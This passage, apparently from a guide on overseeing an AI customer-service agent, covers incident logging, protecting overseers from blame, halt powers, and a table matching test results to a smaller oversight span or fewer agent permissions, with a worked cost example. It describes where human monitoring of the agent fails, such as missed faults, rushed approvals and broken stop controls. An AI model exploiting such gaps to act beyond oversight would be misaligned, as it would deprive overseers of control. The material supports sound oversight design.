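Good records protect overseers, but a log that contains only Priya's name and her clicks would make things worse. It also needs to include:

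- what was on her screen, and whether an alert had fired;
- how many other alerts were waiting and how many conversations were live;
- which controls she had, and whether they worked;
- who had chosen the span, the alert thresholds and the AI agent's permissions.

Elish gives a counterexample in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A company should likewise finish its investigation before it names anyone.

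Overseers also need the authority to act on what they see. The EDPS recommends giving them a formal power to halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. It also recommends reviewing the root cause after a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. An inspector can ask when somebody last halted the system and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has, a drill will show whether overseers are willing to do it.

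### When to cut the span or the permissions

The company should decide before testing which results will lead to changes, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Giving each overseer less to monitor helps when overseers can do the job but have too little time. If they can't prevent the harm even with plenty of time, the AI agent should have fewer permissions.

| Finding | Change |
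|---|---|
| Overseers handle drills well but open alerts late | Smaller span |
| They catch fewer seeded faults when more conversations are live | Smaller span |
| Approvers spend the same few seconds on every request and miss faults | Fewer requests per approver, and a lower limit on what the AI agent may propose |
| The money leaves before anyone can stop it | An approval gate, or no permission to pay |
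| Overseers miss a type of fault even in an announced audit | No permission for that action until they can recognise the fault |
| Audits find harmful false answers on one topic, without alerts | A fixed answer or a worker for that topic |
| The stop control fails in a drill | No actions that depend on it until it works |

Suppose tests show that overseers catch 70% of seeded faults with a span of 20 and 85% with a span of 12. The smaller span requires ten overseers instead of six, which costs an extra £96 an hour. The ten overseers would recognise about four more of the 29 justified alerts an hour, at roughly £22 for each extra alert. That is good value if a missed problem typically costs a customer £50, but the company should first run enough tests to be sure that the difference isn't due to chance.

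For dangerous actions, planning with the lower end of the range is safer. When overseers have caught 42 of 60 faults, the company should assume that they catch only 57% until further tests show otherwise. If that rate is too low for changes to payout accounts, the AI agent shouldn't be making those changes.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the AI agent, since a new model may make errors that overseers haven't learned to recognise. If overseers constantly have to rescue conversations, the EDPS would keep the system out of use until its makers have fixed the underlying problems, a stricter position than DLA Piper's.
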